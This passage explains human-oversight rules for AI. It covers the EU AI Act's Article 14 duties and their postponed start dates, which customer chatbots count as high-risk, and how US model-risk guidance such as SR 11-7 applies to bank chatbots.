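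Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Organisations that use a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every output.

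The EU has postponed these duties. They will start in December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as assessing whether someone qualifies for credit or public benefits, and in August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as lifts and toys.

Most customer chatbots fall outside these duties. A service that explains a returns policy, gives opening hours or tracks a parcel isn't high-risk under the Act, and one that explains the rules on a benefit in general terms probably isn't either. A system that assesses whether a particular person qualifies for the benefit may well be. Ordinary chatbots have a lighter duty to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. EU data protection law separately gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, but answering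 a question about headphones is very unlikely to count as one.

Breeden builds his proposals on SR 11-7, US Federal Reserve guidance on managing the risks of statistical models, which calls for independent validation and continuous monitoring. Current US guidance on model risk, however, excludes generative and agentic AI because the technology is new and changing quickly. Regulators have said they will ask for information on how banks use it. A bank's general duties to manage risk still cover its chatbot, but the guidance doesn't specify how many answers a person must read.
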